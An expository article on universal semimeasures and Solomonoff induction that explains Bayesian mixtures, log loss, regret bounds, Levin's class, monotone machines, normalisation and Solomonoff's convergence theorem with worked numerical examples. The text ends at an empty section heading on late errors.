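# Universal semimeasures as the ideal prediction ensemble, and why limited ensembles still predict well

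## How a weighted ensemble predicts a sequence

A universal semimeasure is an idealised method for predicting sequences. It averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving simpler programs more weight, and over a long sequence it does nearly as well as any predictor that a computer could run. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin, who made it rigorous around 1970. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, so people use limited ensembles, which combine the predictions of a smaller set of predictors. Many of these predict well, even though most of their computation can go to members that contribute almost nothing to the combined prediction. Much of the theory of the universal semimeasure, which is an ensemble of every program, already holds for an ensemble of three.

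Sequence prediction means assigning probabilities to the possible next symbols of a sequence, given all the symbols so far. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives tomorrow's weather, stock charts and the number series in IQ tests as examples. Classification is also sequence prediction if each object in the sequence comes just before its label, because the next symbol is then sometimes a label.

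Three simple predictors are enough to show how a weighted ensemble predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. Regardless of the earlier symbols, the predictors set the probability that the next symbol is 1 at 0.1, 0.5, and 0.9, respectively. The data are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

### Measures and log loss

Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string. The 0.9 predictor gives the string 110 the probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. It gives 1100 the probability 0.0081 and 1101 the probability 0.0729, which add up to 0.081. A measure is any assignment of probabilities to finite strings in which the empty string has probability 1 and the probabilities of a string's extensions by one symbol add up to the probability of the string. In a semimeasure, the extensions may add up to less. Conversely, a measure μ gives a predictor, in which the probability of the symbol a after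 the string x is μ(xa)/μ(x), provided μ(x) is not zero.

Log loss, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 1 bit, one tenth gives 3.32 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a string x is −log₂ μ(x). On the five symbols above, the 0.9 predictor's total loss is 3.93 bits, of which 3.32 come from the single 0. The 0.5 predictor's total loss is 5 bits, and the 0.1 predictor's is 13.44.

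Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, derives the logarithmic score from three requirements for a measure of accuracy. A forecaster should expect the best score only by reporting what she believes, more probability on the actual outcome should never make the score worse, and the score should vary smoothly. Hay concludes that the score must be a logarithm, up to its scale and an added constant. He states the theorem without restriction, but it needs at least three possible outcomes, because with only two, squared error meets the same requirements. For binary data, the better argument for the logarithm is practical. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, point out that arithmetic coding turns any sequential predictor into a compressor. The compressed string is about as many bits long as the predictor's log loss on it, so a predictor with lower log loss produces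 smaller files.

Log loss also has a betting interpretation. Suppose a gambler divides all her money between 0 and 1 before each symbol, in proportion to a predictor's probabilities, and the bookmaker doubles whatever she put on the symbol that occurs. Each additional bit of log loss halves her final capital. If she starts with one unit and follows a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, she has 2.10 units after the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. With a probability of 0.5 she still has one unit, and with 0.1 she has 0.003.

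### The Bayesian mixture

Nobody knows beforehand which of the three predictors will do best. A Bayesian mixture starts from a weight for each member, all positive and adding up to at most 1, and takes the weighted average of the members' measures:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

Here wᵢ is the starting weight, or prior, of member i, and ξ is the mixture. The sum may run over infinitely many members. To predict with it, divide as before: the probability of a after x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Sterkenburg also writes the same predictor in a step-by-step form that is easier to picture. When t − 1 symbols have come in, the mixture's probability for the next one is the average of the members' probabilities under their current weights wᵢ(t). Once the symbol xₜ is known, every weight changes by the rule

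wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) × μᵢ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Z

in which μᵢ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is the probability that member i gave to what happened, and Z is the sum of all the numerators, so that the new weights add up to 1. Z is also the probability that the mixture itself gave to xₜ. (If the starting weights add up to less than 1, one rescales them before the first prediction, which can only reduce the loss.)

With equal starting weights the example runs as follows.

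| Symbol | Weights of the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 predictors before it | Mixture's probability of a 1 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.067, 0.333, 0.600 | 0.713 | 0.487 |
| 0 | 0.009, 0.234, 0.757 | 0.799 | 2.315 |
| 1 | 0.042, 0.581, 0.377 | 0.634 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.007, 0.459, 0.535 | 0.711 | 0.491 |
| next | 0.001, 0.322, 0.677 | 0.770 | |

The mixture's total loss is 4.95 bits, and it assigns a probability of 0.77 to the next symbol being 1. The weights change quickly at this scale. The one 0 in the data halves the weight of the 0.9 predictor and puts the 0.5 predictor ahead, and one more 1 is enough to reverse their order.

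Suppose a gambler splits one unit of money into three equal pots, bets each pot by one predictor's probabilities, and never moves money between them. She ends with the average of 2.10, 1.00 and 0.003, which is 1.03 units. A gambler who bets by the mixture's own probabilities ends with the same amount. The weights in the table are the shares of the first gambler's money in each pot.

Whether to call this method Bayesian is a matter of interpretation. Hutter treats the weights as degrees of belief. Each member is a hypothesis about the environment, the process that generates the data, and Bayes' rule updates the weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the same formula but avoid Bayesian vocabulary because they do not assume that any member generated the data. The main guarantee does not depend on interpreting the weights as beliefs.

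### A bound that holds on every sequence

Regret is the total loss of a predictor minus the total loss of the one it is compared with. The mixture's regret against the 0.9 predictor is 4.95 − 3.93 = 1.02 bits. A proof of two lines limits how large it could have been. For any member i and any string x,

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The first line holds because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is wᵢ μᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the second line. Its left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is member i's total loss. So the regret against member i is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, however long the sequence is. With three equal weights the limit is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the regret in the example stays below it. In the gambler's terms, her total is always at least the amount in her best pot, which started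 with a third of her money.

The limit on regret does not depend on where the data come from. *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) lets an adversary choose the symbols and even the members' predictions, and proves that the limit is essentially the best possible. When the number of members, N, is large and the sequence is long, some ensembles force every prediction method, Bayesian or not, to incur a regret close to log₂ N in the worst case. Other ways of measuring loss have bounds of different forms.

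On a whole string x, the mixture never predicts better than the member that does best on x, because ξ(x) is a weighted average of the members' probabilities for x and so cannot exceed the largest of them. It can beat the other members, and in the example it finishes 0.05 bits ahead of the 0.5 predictor.

The guarantee limits the mixture's total loss relative to that of its best member. The mixture can still do badly in a single round, as when it loses 2.3 bits on the lone 0, and it does badly overall when every member does. On the string 0101…, continued to 32 symbols, the best of the same three predictors is the 0.5 predictor, which loses 32 bits, and the mixture loses about 33.6, even though the pattern is obvious. If we add a fourth member that predicts strict alternation starting with 0, and give all four the weight 1/4, the mixture loses at most 2 bits on the entire string, because the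 new member loses none. Including the new member does little harm on strings where it is useless, since the limit on regret against the other three rises only from 1.58 bits to 2.

The members' starting weights need not be equal. The mixture's regret is at most 1 bit relative to a member with a starting weight of one half, and at most about 10 bits relative to a member with a weight of one thousandth. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) makes the general point that if some member predicts well, the mixture will too. The weights determine how far the mixture can lag behind each successful member, and since they must add up to no more than 1, a larger weight for one member leaves less for the others. In an infinite ensemble the weights must shrink towards zero, so the interesting choice is the order in which they shrink.

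### Cheap in bits, expensive in computation

With equal weights, the bound on an ensemble's extra loss grows only logarithmically with its size. An ensemble of 1,024 members loses at most 10 bits more in total than its best member. Over a sequence of 10,000 symbols, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. For a little over a million members, the bound is 20 bits, and each further doubling adds one bit.

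Computing time grows much faster than the regret bound as members are added. Every member has to predict every symbol, and every weight has to be updated, so 1,024 members take about 1,024 times the work of one. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) notes that, for the whole family of weight-multiplying methods, the regret guarantee scales with log N while computing time grows in proportion to N, the number of members. Hazan and Koren add that N is often exponentially large in applications, for example when the members are all the paths through a network. An ensemble of 2¹⁰⁰ members has a regret of at most 100 bits, but it is far too large to run member by member.

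A cleverer method can sometimes avoid this work, if the members share a structure that lets one calculation serve many of them. For ensembles without such structure, and for losses between 0 and 1, Hazan and Koren prove that the total computing time needed to bring the average regret down must grow roughly as the square root of N, even if the player has a subroutine that instantly finds the best member for any mix of past outcomes. Without the subroutine, it grows as N. Algorithms designed for log loss don't avoid the work either. The one in *Soft-Bayes* (2019) takes time proportional to the number of members in each round, which the paper lists among its merits.

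A 10-bit number is enough to identify one member out of 1,024. Someone who knew the number of the one good member could run only that predictor. Without that number, the mixture has a regret of at most 10 bits, but it runs 1,023 additional predictors.

Computational inefficiency in an ensemble is therefore different from loss of accuracy. An ensemble is inefficient if it needs much more computation than a single predictor of the same accuracy, whereas loss of accuracy means a higher log loss. A large Bayesian mixture can be extremely inefficient and still lose almost no accuracy. A single predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 uses little computation and is efficient for its accuracy, but it predicts an alternating string badly.

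Even the small example has some waste. After five symbols, the 0.1 predictor has a weight of 0.0009 but still takes a third of the computation. Dropping it would change the probability of the next 1 only from 0.770 to 0.771, but would also remove the guarantee that bounds the mixture's loss relative to that predictor. If the environment changed and ten 0s arrived in a row, the 0.1 predictor would have the largest weight of the three. A mixture without it would keep losing about 1 bit on each 0, compared with 0.15 bits for the 0.1 predictor. Whether a low-weight predictor is worth the computation depends on what the environment is likely to do.

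### Finding the best member, or beating all of them

So far we have treated an ensemble as a way to find its best member. People also combine predictors to predict better than any member does alone. A Bayesian mixture is designed to find the best member and can do badly when the goal is to beat every member.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, responded to a researcher who had found that Bayesian averaging came last in a comparison of combination methods and suspected a flaw in it. Minka replied that the method is a "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one member produced all the data, and it spreads its weight over several members only while the data leave unclear which one did. In his example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle by itself is one hypothesis about the class.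 An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. The Bayesian average starts near the equal vote and gets worse as data accumulate, because its weight shifts to the one circle that fits slightly better than the other two. Minka notes that error rates of 20% and 19.99% would eventually be enough to cause this.

The same thing happens with the three coin-like predictors. Suppose the environment produces 1s independently with probability 0.7, which no member assigns. The 0.5 predictor has the lowest expected log loss of the three, so over time it gets nearly all the weight, and the mixture keeps losing about 0.12 bits per symbol more than necessary. A fixed equal average of the 0.5 and 0.9 predictors assigns exactly 0.7 and avoids this excess. Even on the original five symbols, this average loses 3.80 bits, while the best member loses 3.93. This is consistent with the bound,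 which compares the mixture only with its members, and this average is not one of them.

Minka's solution is to include combinations of predictors among the candidates, so that Bayesian averaging over the candidates will find a good combination. In the example, adding the half-and-half average as a fourth member, with all four weighted equally, limits the regret against that average to 2 bits. Another option is stacking, which chooses the weights according to how well the combined prediction performs and so does not assume that one member is right. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, compares the two approaches and describes aggregation in general as more stable and flexible than selecting a single model. Much of the practical benefit of averaging trained models comes from this kind of combination, and the log₂(1/wᵢ) bound does not account for it.

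Minka's objection matters less as the ensemble grows richer, because combining the members again adds nothing if the ensemble already contains every useful combination of them. This is one advantage of the most inclusive ensemble anyone has proposed, whose members are computer programs.

### Programs as members

Talking about every program requires a definition of a computer, and the standard one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states, an endless tape divided into squares, and a fixed table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the rule for its current state and that symbol determines what it prints, which way it moves, and which state comes next. The entry on *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-state machine that prints 0101… forever, the same pattern that the three predictors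 failed to predict. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which says that every function a step-by-step procedure can compute can also be computed by some Turing machine. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a function can be computable even if it needs far more of them than any real computer could provide. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reads any other machine's rule table from its own tape and then imitates that machine. A modern computer running software is a finite version of a universal machine.

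The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares two strings of 32 symbols. The string 0101… has the short description "16 repetitions of 01", while 11001000011000011101111011101100 presumably has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity of a measure is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program of fixed length. Sterkenburg warns that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because for any one string, two suitably chosen machines can give complexities that differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

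By the usual convention, no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 over all objects, as starting weights must. If each measure μ in an ensemble has the weight 2^(−K(μ)), the two-line proof shows that the ensemble's regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits, the length of the shortest program for μ.

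## How the universal semimeasure is built

An ensemble with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) could contain every computable measure, that is, every measure whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired accuracy. There are no more computable measures than programs, so all of them can have positive weights. Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed four models of induction, with few rigorous results. According to Sterkenburg, one of the models is exactly this mixture, and Solomonoff already noted that it is not computable. The reason is that no program can list its members.

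### Why no program can list the computable measures

Suppose a program could print a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … containing all the computable measures and nothing else. Another program could then calculate the mixture with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to any accuracy, because members far down the list have too little weight to matter. We could then build a sequence that the mixture predicts badly. At each step, we estimate the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 and write down a symbol whose probability is below 0.6. Such a symbol always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. The mixture therefore loses more than 0.73 bits on every symbol.

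But a program generates this sequence, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is computable and must be on the list, say in position 50. Its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, so by the regret bound the mixture loses at most 50 bits on the entire sequence. That is a contradiction, so the list cannot exist. The argument is a variant of one the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, as Sterkenburg recounts.

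An algorithm can easily list all programs, but as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can filter out those that do not compute a measure. A program may give sensible answers for every string of up to 1,000 symbols and then run forever on a longer one, and no general test can distinguish a program that will never answer from one that is slow.

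Levin handled this difficulty for probabilities with the equivalent of a standard method from the theory of computable functions. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, so the theory lists all programs and accepts functions that are undefined for some inputs.

### A class that a program can list

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its values from below. For each string, the program prints estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value, but it gives no bound on the remaining error. For example, a number might be defined as 1/2 if a certain program eventually halts and 0 if it never does. We can estimate it by running that program and keeping the estimate at 0 until it halts, then raising it to 1/2. While the program is still running, the true value could be either 0 or 1/2.

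Allowing rising estimates would not by itself enlarge the class. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, shows that a measure that is lower semicomputable is also computable. The probabilities of all strings of length n add up to 1, so rising estimates for the other strings give a falling upper limit for the remaining one, and the calculation can stop when the upper and lower limits are close enough. The upper limit is lost only if some probability may go missing. Levin's class therefore consists of lower semicomputable semimeasures, which satisfy

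ν(ε) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

where ε is the empty string.

A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures. It goes through all programs in turn and reads each one's output as a series of lower bounds of the form "the string x has probability at least r". It accepts a bound only if some semimeasure satisfies it together with all the bounds accepted so far from that output. For example, if the accepted bounds are 0.4 for 00 and 0.3 for 01, then the string 0 must have probability at least 0.7. A further bound of 0.5 for the string 1 would require the empty string to have at least 1.2, which is more than the allowed 1, so the procedure skips it. The smallest semimeasure that satisfies the accepted bounds grows as more are accepted, and its limit is always a lower semicomputable semimeasure, whatever the program outputs. The list is complete because every lower semicomputable semimeasure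 ν has a program that approximates it from below, and ν satisfies all of that program's bounds, so the procedure never skips one.

Hutter credits Levin with discovering that such a list exists, in a 1970 survey by Alexander Zvonkin and Levin. The list has repetitions because many programs approximate the same semimeasure. The repetitions are harmless, since the weights of the copies add up.

### Machines that read coin flips

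A semimeasure in this class can also be described as a computer that reads random bits and prints symbols. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* traces the idea of predicting by machine to a discussion with the computer scientist John McCarthy in the 1950s. McCarthy suggested that if people saw a machine print the beginning of a sequence and then keep going, they would accept the continuation as a reasonable extrapolation.

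The computer has to be a monotone machine. This is a Turing machine that reads its input from one tape, moving only forwards, and writes its output on another, also moving only forwards, with a further tape for its calculations. It can never take back a symbol it has written. Put the results of fair coin flips on the input tape of a monotone machine T, and let λ_T(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular input of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

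λ_T(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. These are the inputs p for which T has read exactly p at the moment it writes the last symbol of x. It may go on to write more.

For example, a machine might print 1s forever if its first input bit is 1 and print nothing if it is 0. Every output begins with the empty string, which therefore has probability 1. Half of the time the output begins with 1, and it never begins with 0, so the probabilities of the two extensions of the empty string add up to 1/2 instead of 1. No more probability is lost after that, because 1, 11, 111 and so on all have probability 1/2.

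A machine can stop producing output either by halting or by computing forever without writing anything more. Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2017) state that an algorithm induces a computable measure if it produces infinite output with probability 1, and a lower semicomputable semimeasure otherwise. λ_T is lower semicomputable because we can approximate λ_T(x) from below. We run T for n steps on every input of up to n bits, add up the probabilities of the inputs whose output already begins with x, counting none twice, and then increase n. The total never falls, but we can't tell how close it is to its final value, because a machine that has written nothing for a long time may still write something.

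Levin also proved the converse, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, shows how to build the machine piece by piece. For example, when the estimate for the string 01 rises by 1/8, the construction takes inputs with a total probability of 1/8 on which the machine has so far printed only 0, and makes the machine print 01 on them. There are enough such inputs in the long run because a semimeasure never gives 00 and 01 together more probability than it gives 0.

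### One machine that imitates all the others

Monotone machines have finite rule tables, so a program can list them as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Give each machine Tᵢ a code word cᵢ, chosen so that no code word is the beginning of another. A universal monotone machine U reads a code word and from then on treats the rest of its input exactly as Tᵢ would. The universal semimeasure M is the probability distribution of U's output when its input consists of coin flips:

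M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for x on U

A toy machine with only three programs shows how this can be used for prediction. It prints 000… forever on input 0 and 0101… forever on input 10. After reading 11, it copies the remaining input bits to the output.

| String x | Minimal programs for x | M(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 110 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 |
| 01 | 10, 1101 | 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 |
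| 010 | 10, 11010 | 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32 |
| 011 | 11011 | 1/32 |

After 01, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 9/32 divided by 5/16, which is 0.9. The toy is also a Bayesian mixture, like the one with three coin-like predictors. Its members are the constant sequence, the alternating sequence and a fair coin, with starting weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The string 01 rules out the constant sequence and leaves the alternating sequence with a weight of 0.8 and the coin with 0.2, so the prediction for 0 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

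Each minimal program is deterministic, and the fair coin is represented only by a large family of programs that begin with 11 and spell out their own output. Hutter (2011) similarly observes in *Universal Learning Theory* that M, a weighted sum over deterministic programs, is as rich as a mixture over all the probabilistic members of Levin's class, because averaging many deterministic sequences produces those members.

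### The same object as a mixture

The other standard definition skips the universal machine and mixes Levin's list directly:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's position in the list. To see how the definitions are related, sort the programs in the sum for M by the code word they begin with. A program cᵢp has probability 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) × 2^(−ℓ(p)), and adding up over p gives

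M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) λ_Tᵢ(x)

So M is a mixture of the semimeasures of all monotone machines. By Levin's theorem, these are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each machine's weight is the probability that coin flips produce its code word.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the converse in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Any mixture of the whole class with positive, lower semicomputable weights that add up to at most 1 is the output distribution of some universal machine fed with coin flips. The only exception is trivial and concerns the empty string, which has probability 1 for a machine, since every output begins with it, but less than 1 for a mixture, because some members of the class give it less. The proof breaks each weight into powers of two, so a member with weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, receives one code word of two bits and another of three. Sterkenburg later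 calls results of this kind representation theorems, because they connect descriptions that look very different.

The theorem equates two sets of semimeasures, so choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing starting weights. The objection that the weights in a Bayesian mixture are arbitrary therefore applies equally to the choice of machine. For a fixed machine, the formulas for M and ξ may still give different values, but an older result shows that each is at most a constant multiple of the other.

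Sterkenburg's 2015 paper extended the theorem after repairing a gap in the original proof, which had not shown that the constructed machine was universal. The input bits need not come from a fair coin. A coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten gives the same set of semimeasures, as does any computable source that assigns positive probability to every code word but not to any single infinite sequence. With the biased coin, the input 11 has probability 0.81 and the input 0 has probability 0.1, so a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. Sterkenburg concludes that the link between M and a preference for short programs may come from how people usually write M down.

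Hutter had argued that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are the best choice because they are at least a fixed fraction of any other lower semicomputable weights. Sterkenburg shows that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property. Levin's list includes mixtures among its members, so one can move weight from a mixture to its components without changing the weighted sum. Because the same mixture can be written with different weights, its weights are much less definite than those of the three coin-like predictors.

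### Dominance

All these versions share one property, dominance. A semimeasure dominates another if it is at least a fixed positive fraction of it on every string. The toy mixture dominates the fair coin with a fraction of 1/4. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure:

M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) for every string x

The constant c depends on the universal machine but not on x or ν. As before, dominance limits the regret against ν, here to K(ν) bits plus a constant, and the error bounds for M follow. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) obtains a dominant member without any machine, by repeatedly averaging semimeasures. The semimeasure averaged in last gets weight 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on.

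A mixture over any countable ensemble dominates every member of the ensemble, but Levin's class is unusual because it also contains its mixture. A mixture of the three coin-like predictors is not one of the three, and a mixture of all computable measures is not a computable measure. In Hutter's comparison of seven classes, no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures, where limit-computable means that the estimates converge but may go up and down on the way. Levin's class lies between these two and has a universal member, as does a larger class that Jürgen Schmidhuber found later. Hutter adds that, for prediction, M's membership in its own class matters only because it makes M computable in at least the weak sense of approximation from below.

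A semimeasure can dominate the whole class without being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues construct an example by taking a dominant semimeasure, resetting the probabilities of the strings 0 and 1 to one half each, and halving those of all longer strings. The result still dominates the class, but it loses no probability at the first symbol, whereas every universal mixture loses some at every string.

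### How much probability goes missing

The loss is unavoidable because some short program always makes U run the rest of its input and stop after n symbols. Specifying n takes K(n) bits. Wood and colleagues deduce that at any string x of length n, the fraction of M(x) lost is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). For most numbers, K(n) is roughly between log₂ n and log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, so around the thousandth symbol this minimum is typically between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth, times the constant. The minimum is larger at lengths that are easy to describe, such as 2²⁰.

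There is also an upper limit on the missing fractions. *Abstracts of Selected Publications* summarises a result that Solomonoff published in 2008. If the sequence comes from a distribution of complexity k, the expected sum of the missing fractions over all symbols is at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Because this sum is finite even for an endless sequence, the fraction shrinks towards zero. It therefore matters most early on, when M has little data to predict from.

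One change makes the toy machine lose probability. If the prefix 110 copies random bits and 111 prints 01 and then stops, M(01) is 13/32, M(010) is 17/64 and M(011) is 1/64. After 01, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.654 and 1 with probability 0.038, which leaves 0.308 unassigned.

### What the missing probability might mean

The most literal interpretation is that the sequence may end, so that 0.308 is the probability that nothing follows 01. This fits the mathematics well, since Hay proves that each semimeasure in which the empty string has probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite sequences together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this interpretation in its theory of agents that predict one another. Other researchers studying idealised agents have gone further and equated the end of the sequence with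 the agent's death, though Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide.

Sterkenburg objects that sequence prediction is supposed to be general because a sequence can encode anything. If an ending is a real possibility, the sequence could encode that too, for instance with a stop symbol. The objection seems right. If a stop symbol were added, M would learn to predict it like any other symbol, but M would still lose some probability at every string, and there would be no event left for that loss to represent.

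Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions, rather than predicted that the sequence ends, so its share of the probability could belong to any continuation. A semimeasure then stands for a set of measures, one for each way of distributing the missing part. After 01, the probability of 0 on the toy machine lies between 0.654 and 0.962. A forecaster who must act on such a range needs a further rule. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that assumes the worst case. Under it, a bet that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 is worth 0.654, and a bet that pays 1 on the opposite outcome is worth 0.038. They acknowledge that ignorance does not in itself justify this pessimism.

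Sterkenburg treats the semimeasure primarily as a formal necessity that needs no further interpretation. This best explains why some probability is missing. If none were missing, anything in the class that could be approximated from below would be fully computable, and no algorithm could list the class. Once the gap exists, it can be used to represent either the possibility that the sequence ends or the predictor's ignorance. Which use suits a given problem depends on whether the process being predicted can really stop.

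### Normalising it away

Solomonoff wanted a predictor whose probabilities add up to 1, and in 1978 he published a method for restoring them. Start with M′(ε) = 1 and, at each step, share out the whole probability of a string between its extensions in the proportions that M gives them:

M′(xa) = M′(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the toy example, normalization changes 0.654 and 0.038 to 0.944 and 0.056. One can picture this as feeding random bits to the machine, keeping the runs whose output begins with 01, and discarding those that never print another symbol.

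Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that normalising M discards useful information about whether the sequence will end. Campbell imagines a black box that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. Unless the box is guaranteed to run for ever, a forecaster should give probabilities to three outcomes: a 0, a 1 and no further symbol. The unnormalised M already does this. One of Campbell's examples, borrowed from the statistician Chris Wallace, is a process that reports the properties of every stable isotope in order of atomic weight. It stops after lead-208, and a good forecaster with enough data should predict this. Campbell adds that the second law of thermodynamics makes it unlikely that any real process goes on for ever.

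Campbell's main argument is that M is "more universal" than M′ because it also dominates the distributions of processes that can stop. This holds only if dominance is defined to count stopping as an outcome. On ordinary strings, M′(x) is never smaller than M(x), so M′ dominates everything that M does, and the normalised predictor never has a higher total log loss than M on the observed symbols. Campbell's case is therefore strong if the task includes predicting the end of the sequence, but weak if the task is to predict the next symbol given that there will be one.

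Campbell's technical objections apply in either case. There are several ways to normalise, which give different results, and there is no compelling reason to prefer one. Robert Solovay showed that any of them changes the relative probabilities along some sequence by an unbounded factor. Normalisation also makes M harder to compute. M can be approximated from below, but M′ is only limit-computable. This matters for the probabilities of whole strings but hardly for prediction, because M's own probability for the next symbol is a ratio of two values that are each approximated from below, and this ratio cannot be approximated from below either.

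## What the universal ensemble guarantees and why it averages

Dominance limits M's regret and also how much M's probabilities can differ from the true ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable measure μ generates the data, M's predictions converge to those of μ, and the total error is small if μ is simple.

### From dominance to convergence

The proof starts from dominance, M(x) ≥ w μ(x), where w is 2^(−K(μ)) times a constant. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is therefore never more than 1/w, and the same limit applies to its average logarithm:

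E[log₂(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ log₂(1/w)

Here E is the average over strings x of a given length, weighted by their probability under μ. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per symbol. Given the past, the expected value of the term for symbol t is

Dₜ = Σₐ μ(a | past) × log₂(μ(a | past) / M(a | past))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss, in bits, that M incurs on average at step t by using its own probabilities instead of μ's. M can by chance have a lower total loss than μ on a particular sequence, but Dₜ is never negative. The expected total divergence over a sequence of any length is at most log₂(1/w), which is K(μ) bits plus a constant.

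The last step turns bits into errors in the probabilities. For any two predictions, the squared differences between their probabilities, summed over the possible symbols, are at most ln 2 times the divergence in bits. For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 0.9 and a predictor gives 0.77, both symbols' probabilities are off by 0.13. The squared errors add up to 0.034, and ln 2 times the divergence is 0.057. Applying this inequality at every step gives Solomonoff's theorem:

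Σₜ E[Σₐ (μ(a | past) − M(a | past))²] ≤ (ln 2) K(μ) + constant

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state the same result for any countable ensemble that contains the true measure, with ln(1/w) as the bound. Solomonoff's version counts only the error in the probability of a 0, so its bound is half as large.

If K(μ) is 100 and we ignore the constant, the expected total squared error is at most 69.3, even over an infinite sequence. Every step with a squared error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 6,900. In binary prediction, a squared error of 0.01 means that M's probability for a 1 is off by about 0.07.

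A finite expected total also implies that the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2006) also show that a total far above the limit is very unlikely, in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If K(μ) = 100, the chance that this distance reaches 0.01 on more than about 8,900 steps is less than one in 20,000.

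If the environment is deterministic, so that μ gives one sequence probability 1, the log loss bound limits M's total loss to 100 bits. M loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose a forecaster chooses an action at each step, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next symbol. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, compares the expected loss of someone who acts on M's probabilities with that of someone who knows μ. The squared differences between these losses add up to at most 2 (ln 2) K(μ) plus a constant. For K(μ) = 100, the first term is about 139.

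### Late errors and incomputable environments

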